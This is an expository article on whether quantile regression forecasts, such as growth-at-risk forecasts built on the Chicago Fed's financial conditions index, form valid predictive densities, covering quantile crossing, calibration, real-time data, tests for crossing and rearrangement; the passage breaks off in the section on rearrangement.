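# Do quantile forecasts from regression form a valid predictive density out of sample, and how can this be checked?

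## Quantile regression and what a forecast distribution must satisfy

Quantile regression estimates how a quantile of an outcome depends on other variables. The τ-quantile is the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and only one outcome in twenty falls at or below the 0.05-quantile. Ordinary least-squares regression describes only the mean of the outcome, but quantile regressions at several levels can also describe its spread. Many forecasters present these quantile estimates together as a forecast distribution, which gives the probability of any range of future outcomes. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) introduced the method to estimate one quantile at a time. The method does not ensure that the separate estimates are consistent with each other or that they hold at dates outside the estimation data.

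### A forecaster of economic growth

A forecaster wants, at the end of each quarter, a distribution for US GDP growth over the coming year. She defines this growth as the average of the next four annualized quarterly growth rates, excluding the current quarter, as in *Uniform Inference for Parameters Identified by Conditional Quantile Restrictions* (2026). Her predictor is the National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago computes weekly from 105 measures of money, debt and equity markets and the banking system. A positive value means financial conditions are tighter than average. She runs the quantile regression at the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, which gives her five quantile forecasts for each forecast date.

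This is a simpler version of the design in Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone's *Vulnerable Growth* (2016), which also uses current GDP growth as a predictor. They found that the lower quantiles of future growth move a great deal with financial conditions, while the upper ones hardly move. When conditions tighten, the median falls and the distribution widens, mostly downwards. Their work led to a large literature on growth-at-risk, a low quantile of the growth distribution, often the 5% one. A single quantile regression is enough to estimate growth-at-risk, but estimating the probability of negative growth or the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases requires the distribution.

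### Distribution function, quantile function and density

Write Y for the outcome and x for the predictors. The distribution function F(y|x) is the probability that Y falls at or below y when the predictors equal x. It climbs from 0 to 1 as y increases and never turns down, since every case of growth below 1% is also a case of growth below 2%. The quantile function runs the other way, from probabilities to values:

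Q(τ|x) = inf{ y : F(y|x) ≥ τ },

the smallest value at which the distribution function reaches τ. Where F is continuous and strictly increasing, Q is simply its inverse. The density f(y|x) is the slope of F.

Any one of the three yields the other two. Adding up the density to the left of y gives F(y|x), and inverting F gives Q. To go from Q back to F, draw a number U at random between 0 and 1 and compute Q(U|x). The result has the distribution F, so F(y|x) is the share of levels u for which Q(u|x) ≤ y. And differentiating the identity F(Q(τ|x)|x) = τ with respect to τ gives the density directly:

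f(Q(τ|x)|x) = 1 / Q′(τ|x).

The density is high where the quantiles lie close together and low where they lie far apart. If q₁ and q₂ are the quantiles at levels τ₁ < τ₂, the interval between them holds probability τ₂ − τ₁, so the average density over it is (τ₂ − τ₁)/(q₂ − q₁).

Suppose that growth, given today's conditions, is normal with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 2 points. The 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are then −0.79, 1.15, 2.50, 3.85 and 5.79. Half the probability lies between 1.15 and 3.85, so the average density there is 0.185 per percentage point, slightly below the true density of 0.20 at the median. Recovering the exact density requires the quantile function Q at every level, but the forecaster has it at only five.

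### Pinball loss and the linear model

Quantile regression rests on a loss function whose expected value is smallest at the quantile, much as expected squared error is smallest at the mean. This is pinball loss (some authors call it check loss or tick loss):

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u < 0}),

where u is the outcome minus the forecast and 1{u < 0} equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.05, an outcome one point above the forecast costs 0.05 and an outcome one point below it costs 0.95. A forecaster who faces these penalties will set her number low enough that outcomes seldom land beneath it.

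How low exactly? Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, has a short proof for the case of a unique quantile. The expected loss from a forecast a is

E ρ_τ(Y − a) = τ ∫_{y>a} (y − a) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{y<a} (a − y) dF(y).

Now raise a by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − F(a) the outcome lies above, and the loss shrinks at rate τ. With probability F(a) it lies below, and the loss grows at rate 1 − τ. The net rate of change is

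(1 − τ)F(a) − τ(1 − F(a)) = F(a) − τ.

This is negative when F(a) < τ and positive when F(a) > τ, so the expected loss falls until a reaches the τ-quantile and rises afterwards.

To bring in predictors, Bassett and Koenker let the quantile be a linear function of them:

q_τ(x) = x′β(τ),

where x includes a constant. For the growth forecaster this is a straight line, with an intercept and a slope on the NFCI that may both differ from one level to the next. She estimates β(τ) by choosing the coefficients b that minimise the sum of ρ_τ(y_{t+h} − x_t′b) over her data, where h is the number of quarters between predictor and outcome. At τ = 0.5 this is median regression, which goes back to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century. Koenker recalls that when he and Bassett began in the mid-1970s he knew of nobody who had thought the other levels interesting. They noticed that the fitted line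 always leaves a share of about τ of the estimation data beneath it, which suggested that they had found the regression counterpart of a sample quantile.

Two features of this set-up matter for a forecast distribution. First, it assumes linearity separately at each level, so if the true conditional quantile is curved, the fitted line only approximates it. Koenker calls assuming linearity at every level at once "a leap of faith onto the quagmire of global semiparametric models". Second, the ten coefficients come from five separate minimisations, so the two for the 0.05 line are estimated without regard to the two for the 0.25 line.

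### Three requirements

To form a valid predictive density, her five quantiles must be in order at every forecast date, determine a density, and agree with outcomes.

Quantiles cannot decrease as the level τ rises. The τ-quantile is the smallest y that satisfies F(y|x) ≥ τ, and raising τ can only rule out values of y. Quantile regression lines estimated separately for each level can violate this order. A forecast has a crossing when a quantile at a lower level exceeds one at a higher level, which may result from sampling noise or a badly chosen functional form.

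Take an invented pair of fitted lines, −0.8 − 3x for the 0.05-quantile and 1.2 − 0.5x for the 0.25-quantile, where x is the NFCI. At average conditions, x = 0, the forecasts are −0.8 and 1.2, which looks sensible. At x = −1, when conditions are very loose, they are 2.2 and 1.7. Read as a distribution, this means a 25% probability of growth at or below 1.7% and a 5% probability of growth at or below 2.2%. The probability of growth between 1.7% and 2.2% is therefore 0.05 − 0.25, or minus 20%. The same subtraction works for any crossing. If τ₁ < τ₂ but q₁ > q₂, then

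P(q₂ < Y ≤ q₁) = F(q₁) − F(q₂) = τ₁ − τ₂ < 0.

No distribution has these two numbers as its quantiles, so at least one of them is wrong. The forecaster knows this before she sees the outcome, though she does not know which one is wrong.

Where quantiles cross, the quantile curve Q(u) slopes downward and the density it implies, 1/Q′(u), is negative. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, use the example Q(u) = 5{u + sin(2πu)/π}. Its slope is 5{1 + 2cos(2πu)}, which is negative for u between one third and two thirds. The curve also passes through each value between about 1.96 and 3.04 at three different levels, so it doesn't give a single probability for an outcome below 2.5. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, which deals with 100 quantiles of school test scores, calls crossing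 a "fundamental validity failure, not merely a numerical inconvenience". That seems right for anyone who wants probabilities from the curves. However, the absence of crossing doesn't show that a forecast is good, since a forecaster who announces quantiles of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14% growth every quarter never has a crossing.

Even when the quantiles are in order, they don't determine a unique density. The five levels divide the line into six intervals with probabilities of 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5%, and any density that assigns those probabilities to those intervals fits. The ambiguity matters most in the tails. The lowest 5% of the probability could lie just below −0.8% growth or extend down to −10% without changing any of the five quantiles, but the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases would be very different. Adrian and colleagues remark that noise and approximation error make raw regression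 quantiles hard to turn into a density, and they fit a four-parameter family of curves to them. The shape of the density within each interval, including the tails, then depends on the choice of family.

Calibration is the agreement between forecast distributions and outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe it as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that materialise, so inspecting the forecasts alone cannot establish it. A single outcome cannot establish it either, because growth of 1.3% in one year is compatible with almost any reasonable distribution. The check requires a run of forecasts, over which about 5% of outcomes should fall at or below the 0.05-quantile. If too few or too many do, the forecasts are miscalibrated. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) contains year-ahead forecasts of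 US growth over more than a century. The band from the 5th to the 95th percentile should hold about 90% of outcomes, but after 1970 growth rarely if ever left it.

### Estimation windows and real-time forecasts

A run of forecasts requires a rule for which data go into each one. The forecast horizon h is the number of periods between the date of the forecast and the date of the outcome. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, distinguish three rules, given a first forecast that uses data up to period R:

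- With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, on periods 1 to R, and keeps them for every later forecast, although she feeds in new values of the predictors.
- With a rolling window, she re-estimates each period on the latest R periods and drops the oldest one.
- With an expanding window, which West and McCracken call recursive, she re-estimates each period on everything from period 1 onwards.

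Adrian and colleagues used an expanding window. Their first estimation sample ran from 1973Q1 to 1992Q4 and produced forecasts for 1993Q1 and 1993Q4. They then added one quarter at a time until the end of 2015. That first sample has 80 quarters, but at a horizon of four quarters the last four values of the predictor have no outcome yet, so 76 pairs remain. Only about four of those pairs lie at or below a fitted 5% line.

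A rolling window adapts faster if the economy changes, but it uses fewer observations, which can make estimates in the tail much worse. Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, compared 60 forecasting set-ups for US growth, with starting windows of 30, 60 and 90 quarters. For the lower quantiles, longer starting windows gave lower pinball loss, and expanding windows generally did better than rolling ones. Rolling windows did better for the upper quantiles one quarter ahead.

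All three rules keep later dates out of the estimation, but the data for earlier dates may still reflect information that arrived later. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years, and a simulated out-of-sample exercise normally uses today's figures. A real-time forecast uses only the figures available on the forecast date, known as a data vintage. The Philadelphia Fed keeps a collection of historical GDP vintages. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses this collection to follow each quarter from its advance estimate through its second and third estimates.

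Adrian and colleagues state that their exercise uses only final revised data. *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, nevertheless infers that the procedure would have produced well-calibrated forecasts if someone had run it in real time over the previous two decades. The exercise cannot show this, because the revised data did not yet exist when the forecasts would have been made.

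The financial index is part of the difficulty. The Chicago Fed has published vintages of the NFCI only since May 2011. Some of its components, such as the ratio of corporate debt to GDP, depend on GDP, and the statistical model behind the index re-estimates past values as new data arrive. Amburgey and McCracken therefore rebuilt weekly vintages back to January 1988, using up to 92 of the 105 series. Their real-time value for the start of June 2000 is 0.51, which indicates financial conditions clearly tighter than average, whereas the later official value is −0.06. With a slope of −3, as in the invented 5% line above, that difference would move the forecast by 1.7 percentage points if it lasted a whole quarter. From 1988 to 2021, the variance of the real-time series is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the revised series.

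The revisions do not seem to have produced the original finding. In the same comparison, adding the index lowered average pinball loss in the lower tail by at least 0.35 in logs, or roughly 30%, whether Amburgey and McCracken used revised or real-time values, and the real-time values did better as recessions approached. But a lower loss than a rival model's is not evidence of correct coverage.

In real-time work, the forecaster must also choose which figure for a quarter's GDP growth to use as the outcome: the advance figure, the third estimate or today's figure. When the outcome is close to the forecast quantile, this choice can determine whether it falls above or below the quantile. Amburgey and McCracken scored their forecasts against the advance release and obtained similar results with the other two.

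## Why forecast quantiles cross, and how to test their order

Fitted quantile lines that do not cross in the estimation data can still cross at a new forecast date. Linear quantile regression guarantees that the quantiles are in the correct order only at the average of the predictors over the estimation sample.

### Order at the sample mean

Bassett and Koenker proved this guarantee in 1982, using only the fact that each fitted line minimises its own pinball loss. Take two levels τ₁ < τ₂ and write b₁ and b₂ for the fitted coefficients. Let S₁(b) and S₂(b) be the total pinball loss of coefficients b at each level, summed over n observations. Since b₁ is the best choice at τ₁ and b₂ the best at τ₂,

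S₁(b₁) ≤ S₁(b₂) and S₂(b₂) ≤ S₂(b₁).

Adding the two inequalities and moving the terms in b₂ to the left gives

S₂(b₂) − S₁(b₂) ≤ S₂(b₁) − S₁(b₁).

Both sides now compare the loss from the same residuals at two levels. For a single residual u the difference is ρ_τ₂(u) − ρ_τ₁(u) = (τ₂ − τ₁)u, because the indicator terms cancel. Summing over the sample turns the inequality into

(τ₂ − τ₁) n (ȳ − x̄′b₂) ≤ (τ₂ − τ₁) n (ȳ − x̄′b₁),

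where ȳ and x̄ are the sample averages of the outcome and the predictors. Dividing by (τ₂ − τ₁)n, which is positive, leaves x̄′b₁ ≤ x̄′b₂. The lower quantile cannot exceed the higher one at x̄, though the two may tie.

The proof holds even if the true quantiles are not linear, so finding the quantiles in order at the sample mean is not evidence for the model. It requires both regressions to use the same observations and predictors, because each regression's coefficients must be an available choice in the other's minimisation. The estimated quantile function is also most precise at the mean, according to *quantreg Background* in the documentation for EViews, a statistics package.

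### Where fitted lines meet

Away from the mean, the order of the two fitted quantiles depends on the sign of the gap between them, x′(b₂ − b₁). With one predictor, the gap is a straight line in x. If the two quantile lines have the same slope, the gap is constant and the order holds everywhere. Otherwise, the gap reaches zero at exactly one value of x and is negative on the side farther from the mean.

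Suppose the growth forecaster has fitted these two lines, where x is again the financial conditions index:

q_0.05 = −1 − 2x and q_0.5 = 2.5 − 0.5x.

The gap is 3.5 + 1.5x, which is zero at x ≈ −2.33. If the index ranged from −1.5 to 4 in her estimation sample, she saw no crossing there.

| Index x | 0.05-quantile | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −9.00 | 0.50 | 9.50 |
| −1.5 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
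| −2.33 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0 |
| −3 | 5.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |

In a later quarter, x is −3. The same fitted lines now put the 0.05-quantile at 5% growth and the median at 4%, so the two have crossed. The median minus the 0.05-quantile measures the spread of the lower half of the distribution. The lines imply that this spread shrinks by 1.5 percentage points for every unit by which conditions loosen, so it turns negative once conditions are loose enough.

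With several predictors, the points where two forecast quantiles are equal form a hyperplane (a line for two predictors, a plane for three), and the quantiles are in the right order on only one side of it. The region where all the quantiles are in order is the overlap of several such half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that if the order holds at two points, it holds everywhere on the straight line between them. If the quantiles don't cross at any observation in the sample, they therefore can't cross at any weighted average of those observations, but they may cross outside that set. A new observation can lie outside it even when each predictor is within its own historical range, for example when two predictors that have always risen together move in opposite directions.

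### Sampling noise and a wrong linear form

Even when the true quantiles are linear and in order, their estimates may cross in a finite sample because they are noisy. *Bootstrap inference for quantile-based modal regression* (2020) contains the standard large-sample result. If the linear model is correct, the fitted quantiles are in order with probability approaching one as the sample grows, over a given set of predictor values and for levels away from 0 and 1.

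How easily they do so depends on the size of the true gap relative to the noise. In the earlier normal example, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 0.05- and 0.25-quantiles lie 1.94 points apart, whereas the 0.05- and 0.06-quantiles lie only 0.18 points apart. An estimation error of a few tenths of a point is harmless to the first pair and can reverse the second. Distance from the mean matters too. When the shape of the distribution does not depend on x, the variance of a fitted quantile is proportional to

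1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x_t − x̄)²,

so the noise is greatest at unusual values of the predictor. With only about four observations at or below the fitted 5% line, as in the first estimation window of *Vulnerable Growth*, noise is a plausible explanation for many crossings.

More data will not help if the true quantiles are curved. Suppose that the distance between the median and the 0.05-quantile is really 3.5e^{0.43x}, which is positive for every x. Near x = 0 the line 3.5 + 1.5x follows this curve closely. At x = −3 the true distance is still almost a full point, but the line gives −1. An infinitely long sample would give the forecaster the best-fitting straight lines exactly, and those lines may cross. (They will not do so at the population mean of the predictors, since the proof above works equally well with expectations in place of sums.)

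Schmidt and Zhu (2016), in *Quantile Spacings*, call crossing perhaps the most extreme sign that a predictor's effect on a quantile varies, whereas a linear model assumes it is constant. In their application to daily returns on the S&P 500 index of US shares, the fitted quantiles of a linear model cross about 3% of the time. Daily data usually provide thousands of observations, so noise is a less plausible explanation there than in a sample of 80 quarters, but the 3% rate alone does not establish the cause. Schmidt and Zhu also point out that most proposed remedies assume the linear model is correct and therefore treat crossing as a small-sample problem.

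A linear model whose slopes differ between levels cannot in fact be exactly right for a predictor that moves freely over the whole real line, because non-parallel lines always meet somewhere. Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026), in *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, therefore assume that all their series stay within known bounds. Without bounds, they note, the slopes would have to be the same at every level. The restriction is looser when the predictors are functions of one another. The quantile function

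Q(τ|z) = ½Φ⁻¹(τ) + z + (2τ − 1)z²,

where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function, is linear in z and z² and has a coefficient that varies with τ. It nevertheless rises with τ at every z, because z² is never negative.

### Different predictors at different levels

Two forecast quantiles can cross even when both are exactly right, if they come from models that use different information. Let the outcome be Y = μ + ε, where μ and ε are independent standard normal variables, and suppose that one model has μ as an input and another does not. When μ = 2, the correct 0.4-quantile forecast from the first model is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Without μ, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the correct 0.6-quantile forecast from the second model is 0.36, which is lower than the first model's 0.4-quantile forecast.

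Both models have the right form, and neither has estimation error. Over many dates, 40% of outcomes fall at or below the first forecast and 60% at or below the second, as they should. Yet the forecasts cross whenever μ exceeds 0.61, which happens on 27% of dates. Quantiles of a single distribution never fall as the level rises, but these two forecasts are quantiles of different distributions, one conditional on μ and the other not.

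Forecasters create this situation when they let the data choose the predictors separately for each level. They often use the lasso, which adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients to the pinball loss and so sets some of them to exactly zero. The guarantee at the sample mean still holds if the penalty is the same at both levels, because the penalty terms cancel when the two inequalities are added. It no longer applies if forecasters tune the penalty separately for each level or re-estimate each quantile on its own selected predictors.

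Li and Sherwood (2025), in *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression*, measured how much a common choice of predictors helps. They forecast the monthly return on the S&P 500 in excess of the risk-free rate, one month ahead, at the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. They had 24 candidate predictors and 1,141 months of data, from December 1926 to December 2021. Their method treats the nine coefficients of each predictor as a group and keeps or drops the whole group. They compared it with a separate lasso for each level and with an intermediate method, globally concerned quantile regression, which encourages a common choice without enforcing it. With an expanding window, they made forecasts for every month from January 1965 to December 2021 and counted the months with at least one crossing:

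| Evaluation period | Common selection | Separate lasso | Intermediate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–2021 | 1.90% | 31.87% | 22.08% |
| 1965–1972 | 0.00% | 29.17% | 16.67% |
| 1976–2007 | 2.08% | 40.62% | 28.12% |
| 2010–2019 | 0.83% | 6.67% | 10.83% |

Over the full 684 months, quantiles cross in 13 months under common selection and in 218 under the separate lasso. The coefficients suggest why. In the intermediate method's full-sample fit, the nearness of the Dow Jones index to its lifetime high has a positive effect at level 0.1, none from 0.2 to 0.5, and an effect at only some higher levels. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the usual model of changing spread, in which the coefficient at level τ is a constant plus a multiple of the error's τ-quantile. In that model, the coefficient is zero either at every level or at one level at most.

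The fall in crossing from about 32% to 2% is large, given that the data and candidate predictors were the same, and the separate lasso also crossed far more often in Li and Sherwood's simulations. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unequal information, because the group penalty also changes how strongly each coefficient shrinks. Common selection also doesn't remove the other causes of crossing, since quantiles still crossed in 13 months. In the simulations, the intermediate method did better than the separate lasso when the error variance was constant, but it was the worst of the three when the variance depended on the predictors.

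Fewer crossings did not always mean better forecasts. Compared with the historical quantile, common selection reduced pinball loss by 10.1% at level 0.9, and the separate lasso reduced it by 4.2%. At the median, common selection reduced it by 0.2% and the separate lasso by 0.5%. The intermediate method's forecasts crossed in more than a fifth of all months, but its interval from the 0.1- to the 0.9-quantile contained 79.0% of outcomes, close to the intended 80%.

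### Autoregressions and persistent predictors

A forecaster who uses the outcome's own past as a predictor has less control over how far the predictor strays. Koenker and Xiao (2006), in *Quantile autoregression*, study models of the form

Q(τ|y_{t−1}) = θ₀(τ) + θ₁(τ)y_{t−1},

in which both coefficients may vary with the level. In an ordinary regression, the range of the predictor is a fact about the data that the model takes as given. In an autoregression, the model itself generates the range, because this period's outcome is next period's predictor. An extreme shock today puts tomorrow's forecast at an extreme value of x, which is where non-parallel lines are most likely to be out of order. Koenker and Xiao accordingly describe the crossing problem as "more acute" in autoregressions.

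One of their simulated series shows how the limit arises. It has θ₀(τ) = Φ⁻¹(τ) and θ₁(τ) = 0.85 + 0.25τ, and each observation comes from drawing τ at random between 0 and 1. The slope of the quantile function in τ is

1/φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)) + 0.25y_{t−1},

where φ is the standard normal density. The first term is smallest at the median, where it equals √(2π), or about 2.51. The quantiles are therefore in order at every level only if y_{t−1} is above −2.51/0.25, or about −10. The series has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 4.8, so the limit lies roughly two standard deviations below the mean. The recipe still generates data beyond that point, but the conditional quantiles of those data are no longer straight lines: they have kinks.

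Koenker and Xiao also fitted 49 quantile lines to the US three-month interest rate, using the previous rate as the predictor. The rate varies more from one period to the next when it is high and hardly at all when it is very low, so the lines spread apart at high rates and converge at low ones. They show little crossing overall, but some cross at rates below 4%. Adding a quadratic term that applies only below 8% removed most or all of these crossings, which suggests that the straight-line form caused them.

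They advise treating a linear model as a local approximation. With p predictors, if the quantiles are in order at p + 1 suitably spread points, they are in order throughout the region those points enclose. Extrapolating beyond that region needs caution, especially when forecasts several periods ahead simulate the series step by step, because each simulated value becomes the predictor for the next step. Ando and colleagues note that such simulations often need to recover the quantile level that corresponds to an outcome, which crossing can make ambiguous.

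Persistent predictors make the problem worse. The extreme case is a random walk, a series that equals its previous value plus a new shock and does not tend to return to an average. Suppose that the index in the worked example followed a random walk from 0, with normal quarterly shocks of standard deviation 0.3. The two lines are in the wrong order when the index is below −2.33. The probability of this is 4% after 20 quarters and 22% after 100, and it approaches one half over time. A random walk eventually passes every value, including any point where the lines cross. Re-estimating the lines moves the crossing point, but any two lines that are not parallel will be in the wrong order for some of the values that the predictor will reach.

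The theory of quantile regression with such predictors has the same problem. In *Inference in Predictive Quantile Regressions*, Maynard, Shimotsu and Kuriyama (2023) consider predictors of stock returns, such as the dividend-price ratio, that are so persistent that they are hard to distinguish from a random walk in a sample. If the slopes at two levels differ, the errors around the two quantile lines differ by a multiple of the predictor, so at least one of the errors must be persistent too. To avoid this, Maynard and colleagues assume equal slopes at all levels, as they say the existing literature does explicitly or implicitly. When they later let the effect vary with the level, they make the variation shrink as the sample grows and multiply it by |x + ζ|, where ζ is a constant. This factor keeps the quantiles in order because it cannot be negative.

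Equal slopes rule out crossing, but they also mean the predictor shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread. The growth forecaster turned to quantile regression because financial conditions seem to move the lower quantiles much more than the upper ones, so equal slopes would defeat her purpose. Her index is persistent but probably not a random walk, so different slopes can be a reasonable approximation over the range she has observed, though they are unreliable outside it.

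### Measuring how often and how badly forecasts cross

The simplest measure is the share of forecast dates with at least one crossing. For N dates and K levels, Li and Sherwood define it as

(1/N) Σ_t [1 − 1{q_t(τ₁) ≤ q_t(τ₂) ≤ … ≤ q_t(τ_K)}].

Comparing neighbouring levels is enough to find every date on which the forecast quantiles cross, because if each neighbouring pair is in order, all the quantiles are. Adding levels can only raise the share of dates with a crossing or leave it unchanged, so crossing rates from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same levels.

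A low crossing rate in a short evaluation sample is also weak evidence that crossings are rare. If crossings occurred independently on 3.7% of dates, a forecaster would still have a 5% chance of seeing none in 80 forecasts. Crossings are unlikely to be independent when the predictor is persistent, because it tends to stay for several periods in the range where the quantiles cross, so the effective number of trials is smaller than 80.

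The crossing rate counts a crossing of 0.01 points the same as one of 3 points, so the forecaster should also record the depth, which is the largest amount by which a lower-level quantile exceeds a higher-level one on a given date. Finding the depth requires comparing all pairs of quantiles, not only neighbouring ones. For example, if the quantiles at three successive levels are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, each neighbouring pair crosses by 0.2, but the first exceeds the third by 0.4. Dividing the depth by a typical distance between the outer quantiles makes it comparable across outcomes with different units.

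She should also record which levels cross and the predictor values where they do. A shallow crossing between the 0.05- and 0.06-quantiles probably reflects noise in the tail. When the 0.05-quantile exceeds the median by a full point, as it did at x = −3, the forecast of the whole lower half of the distribution has failed. Crossings that always occur at one end of a predictor's range suggest a curved relationship or a new observation far from the old ones. An R function by Frumento computes an index of crossing for a fitted model, with a frequency table of where crossing occurs. An index computed on the estimation data does not show whether the quantiles cross at a new value of x.

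### Testing whether a crossing is more than noise

These measures describe the fitted quantiles. To judge whether the underlying lines cross as well, the forecaster needs the sampling error of the gap. Fix the predictors at their value x on the forecast date and let

Δ = x′(β(τ₂) − β(τ₁)), with τ₁ < τ₂,

be the gap between the lines that an unlimited sample would give. The null hypothesis is Δ ≥ 0 and the alternative is Δ < 0. The test statistic is the estimated gap divided by its standard error, and only large negative values count against the null.

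The standard error has to come from the joint covariance of the two sets of estimates. If V₁₁ and V₂₂ are their covariance matrices and V₁₂ and V₂₁ the cross-covariances, then

Var(Δ̂) = x′(V₁₁ + V₂₂ − V₁₂ − V₂₁)x.

The cross terms matter because the same observations determine both lines. Koenker and Xiao's limit theorem for the coefficients as a function of the level implies, in large samples,

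V₁₂ = (1/n) τ₁(1 − τ₂) H₁⁻¹JH₂⁻¹.

Here J is the average of x_t x_t′, and H₁ and H₂ are the same average with each term weighted by the conditional density at the τ₁- and τ₂-quantiles, respectively. The variance at a single level τ has the same form, with τ(1 − τ) in place of τ₁(1 − τ₂) and a single H in place of both H₁ and H₂. The density is low in the tails, so H is small there and the variance is large.

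When the shape of the distribution does not depend on x, the correlation between the fitted quantiles at levels τ₁ < τ₂ is √[τ₁(1 − τ₂)/(τ₂(1 − τ₁))]. It is 0.40 for the levels 0.05 and 0.25, and 0.69 for 0.05 and 0.10. If two quantile forecasts have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.375, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.16 + 0.09 − 0.09) = 0.4. Treating the forecasts as independent would give 0.5, and a test using that larger standard error would miss some genuine crossings.

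Suppose the estimated gap is −0.3, with the same standard error of 0.4. The statistic is −0.3/0.4 = −0.75. The critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level is −1.645, so the test does not reject. If the true gap were zero, noise would produce an estimate this low about 23% of the time. The test would reject only if the estimated gap were below about −0.66.

A rejection means that the lines themselves are out of order at this x, beyond what sampling noise would explain. True conditional quantiles given the same information cannot cross, so the linear form must be wrong there for at least one of the two levels, and more data of the same kind will not correct the order. If the two regressions use different predictors, a rejection may only reflect the difference in information, as in the example with μ.

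If the test does not reject, noise could account for the crossing. The forecaster still has to repair the forecast, for instance by sorting the quantiles or re-estimating under a constraint, because a gap of −0.3 implies a negative probability. The true lines may also be out of order. Standard errors are largest far from the mean, where crossings also tend to occur, so the test will often fail to detect a real one.

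The covariance formula assumes a correct linear model at both levels and no leftover dependence between the hits on successive dates. Neither assumption is safe for four-quarter growth measured every quarter, since neighbouring outcomes share three of their four quarters. Maynard and colleagues make a similar point about stock returns, whose large movements cluster in time. A practical alternative is a block bootstrap, in which the forecaster draws blocks of consecutive observations with replacement, refits both lines on each sample, and takes the standard deviation of the gap at the same x across samples.

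Persistent predictors undermine the normal critical value as well. Lee (2015), in *Predictive Quantile Regression with Persistent Covariates*, shows that with a nearly random-walk predictor the usual t-ratio for a slope behaves in large samples like

√(1 − λ²) Z + λη,

where Z is standard normal, η has a skewed, non-normal distribution, and λ is the correlation between shocks to the predictor and the hits, with its sign reversed. If λ is zero, the usual test works. For normal shocks with a correlation of −0.95 between predictor and outcome, Lee's formula gives λ a size of 0.45 at level 0.05 and 0.76 at the median. The gap combines coefficients of this kind, so −1.645 is unreliable for it too. Robust tests exist for a slope at a given level, including those of Lee, of Cai, Chen and Liao (2023), in *A new robust inference for predictive quantile regression*, and of Demetrescu, Rodrigues and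 Taylor (2025), in *Predictive quantile regressions with persistent and heteroskedastic predictors*. Their question is whether a predictor matters at that level, which is different from whether two levels are in order at a new x.

### The worst of many dates and pairs

A forecaster who searches across dates and pairs of levels for the most negative statistic can't compare it with −1.645. With 20 independent tests of gaps that are truly zero, the chance that at least one statistic falls below that value is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The critical value becomes −2.81 for 20 dates, and −3.23 for 20 dates with four neighbouring pairs each. This correction is safe but often too strict, because gaps that come from the same coefficients are strongly correlated.

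With one predictor and one pair of fixed lines, the gap between the lines is linear in x, so it is non-negative over a whole range of x if it is non-negative at both ends. Two tests, one at each end, therefore cover every date when x is in that range. Each test uses a critical value of −1.96.

In other cases the bootstrap can allow for the correlation. For each bootstrap sample, the forecaster subtracts the original estimated gap from the new one, divides by the standard error, and keeps the lowest result over all dates and pairs. The 5% quantile of these minima is the critical value for the worst crossing. *Conditional Quantile Processes based on Series or Many Regressors* (2011) uses this type of one-sided bootstrap test over many levels and predictor values, and proves that it controls the rate of false rejections in large samples. The paper tests the shape of a quantile as a function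 of the predictors, for example whether it never rises with x.

There appears to be no published test specifically for crossing in out-of-sample forecasts, though several related tests exist. *Uniform Asymptotics for Nonparametric Quantile Regression with an Application to Testing Monotonicity* (2015) tests monotonicity in the predictor. *Flexible Specification Testing in Quantile Regression Models* (2021) tests the model at many levels together, but it first converts the fitted quantiles into a distribution function that is increasing by construction, so crossing does not affect the test's validity. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) is closer in method. It uses a bootstrap to test many inequalities on out-of-sample forecasts, but these inequalities compare average losses at different forecast horizons. When it computes the critical value, it leaves out inequalities that the data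 satisfy by a wide margin, which keeps the test from rejecting too rarely. The same step would suit a test of quantile order, because on most dates most pairs of quantiles are far from crossing.

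## Ways of putting quantiles in order, and what they leave unrepaired

When forecast quantiles cross, the simplest repair is to sort them. If the 0.05- and 0.25-quantiles come out at 1.2 and 0.7, the forecaster issues 0.7 and 1.2 instead. She can also replace both with their average, or estimate all the levels together under a constraint that keeps the quantiles in order. Each repair removes the negative probability implied by the crossing. But putting the quantiles in order does not ensure that outcomes fall below each one with the stated probability, and sorting can make coverage wrong where it was correct before.

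### Rearrangement

Rearrangement extends sorting from a handful of quantiles to a whole curve. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* presents it as a way of sampling from the fitted curve:

1. Draw a level U at random between 0 and 1 and compute Q̂(U|x), even if the fitted curve Q̂ slopes downwards in places.
2. Find the distribution function of the result, F̂(y|x) = ∫₀¹ 1{Q̂(u|x) ≤ y} du. This is the share of levels at which the curve lies at or below y. It cannot fall as y rises, because a higher y can only add levels.
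3. Invert it to get the rearranged curve, Q*(u|x) = inf{ y : F̂(y|x) ≥ u }.

On a fine, evenly spaced grid of levels, these steps amount to sorting the fitted values. They don't change a curve that already rises everywhere.

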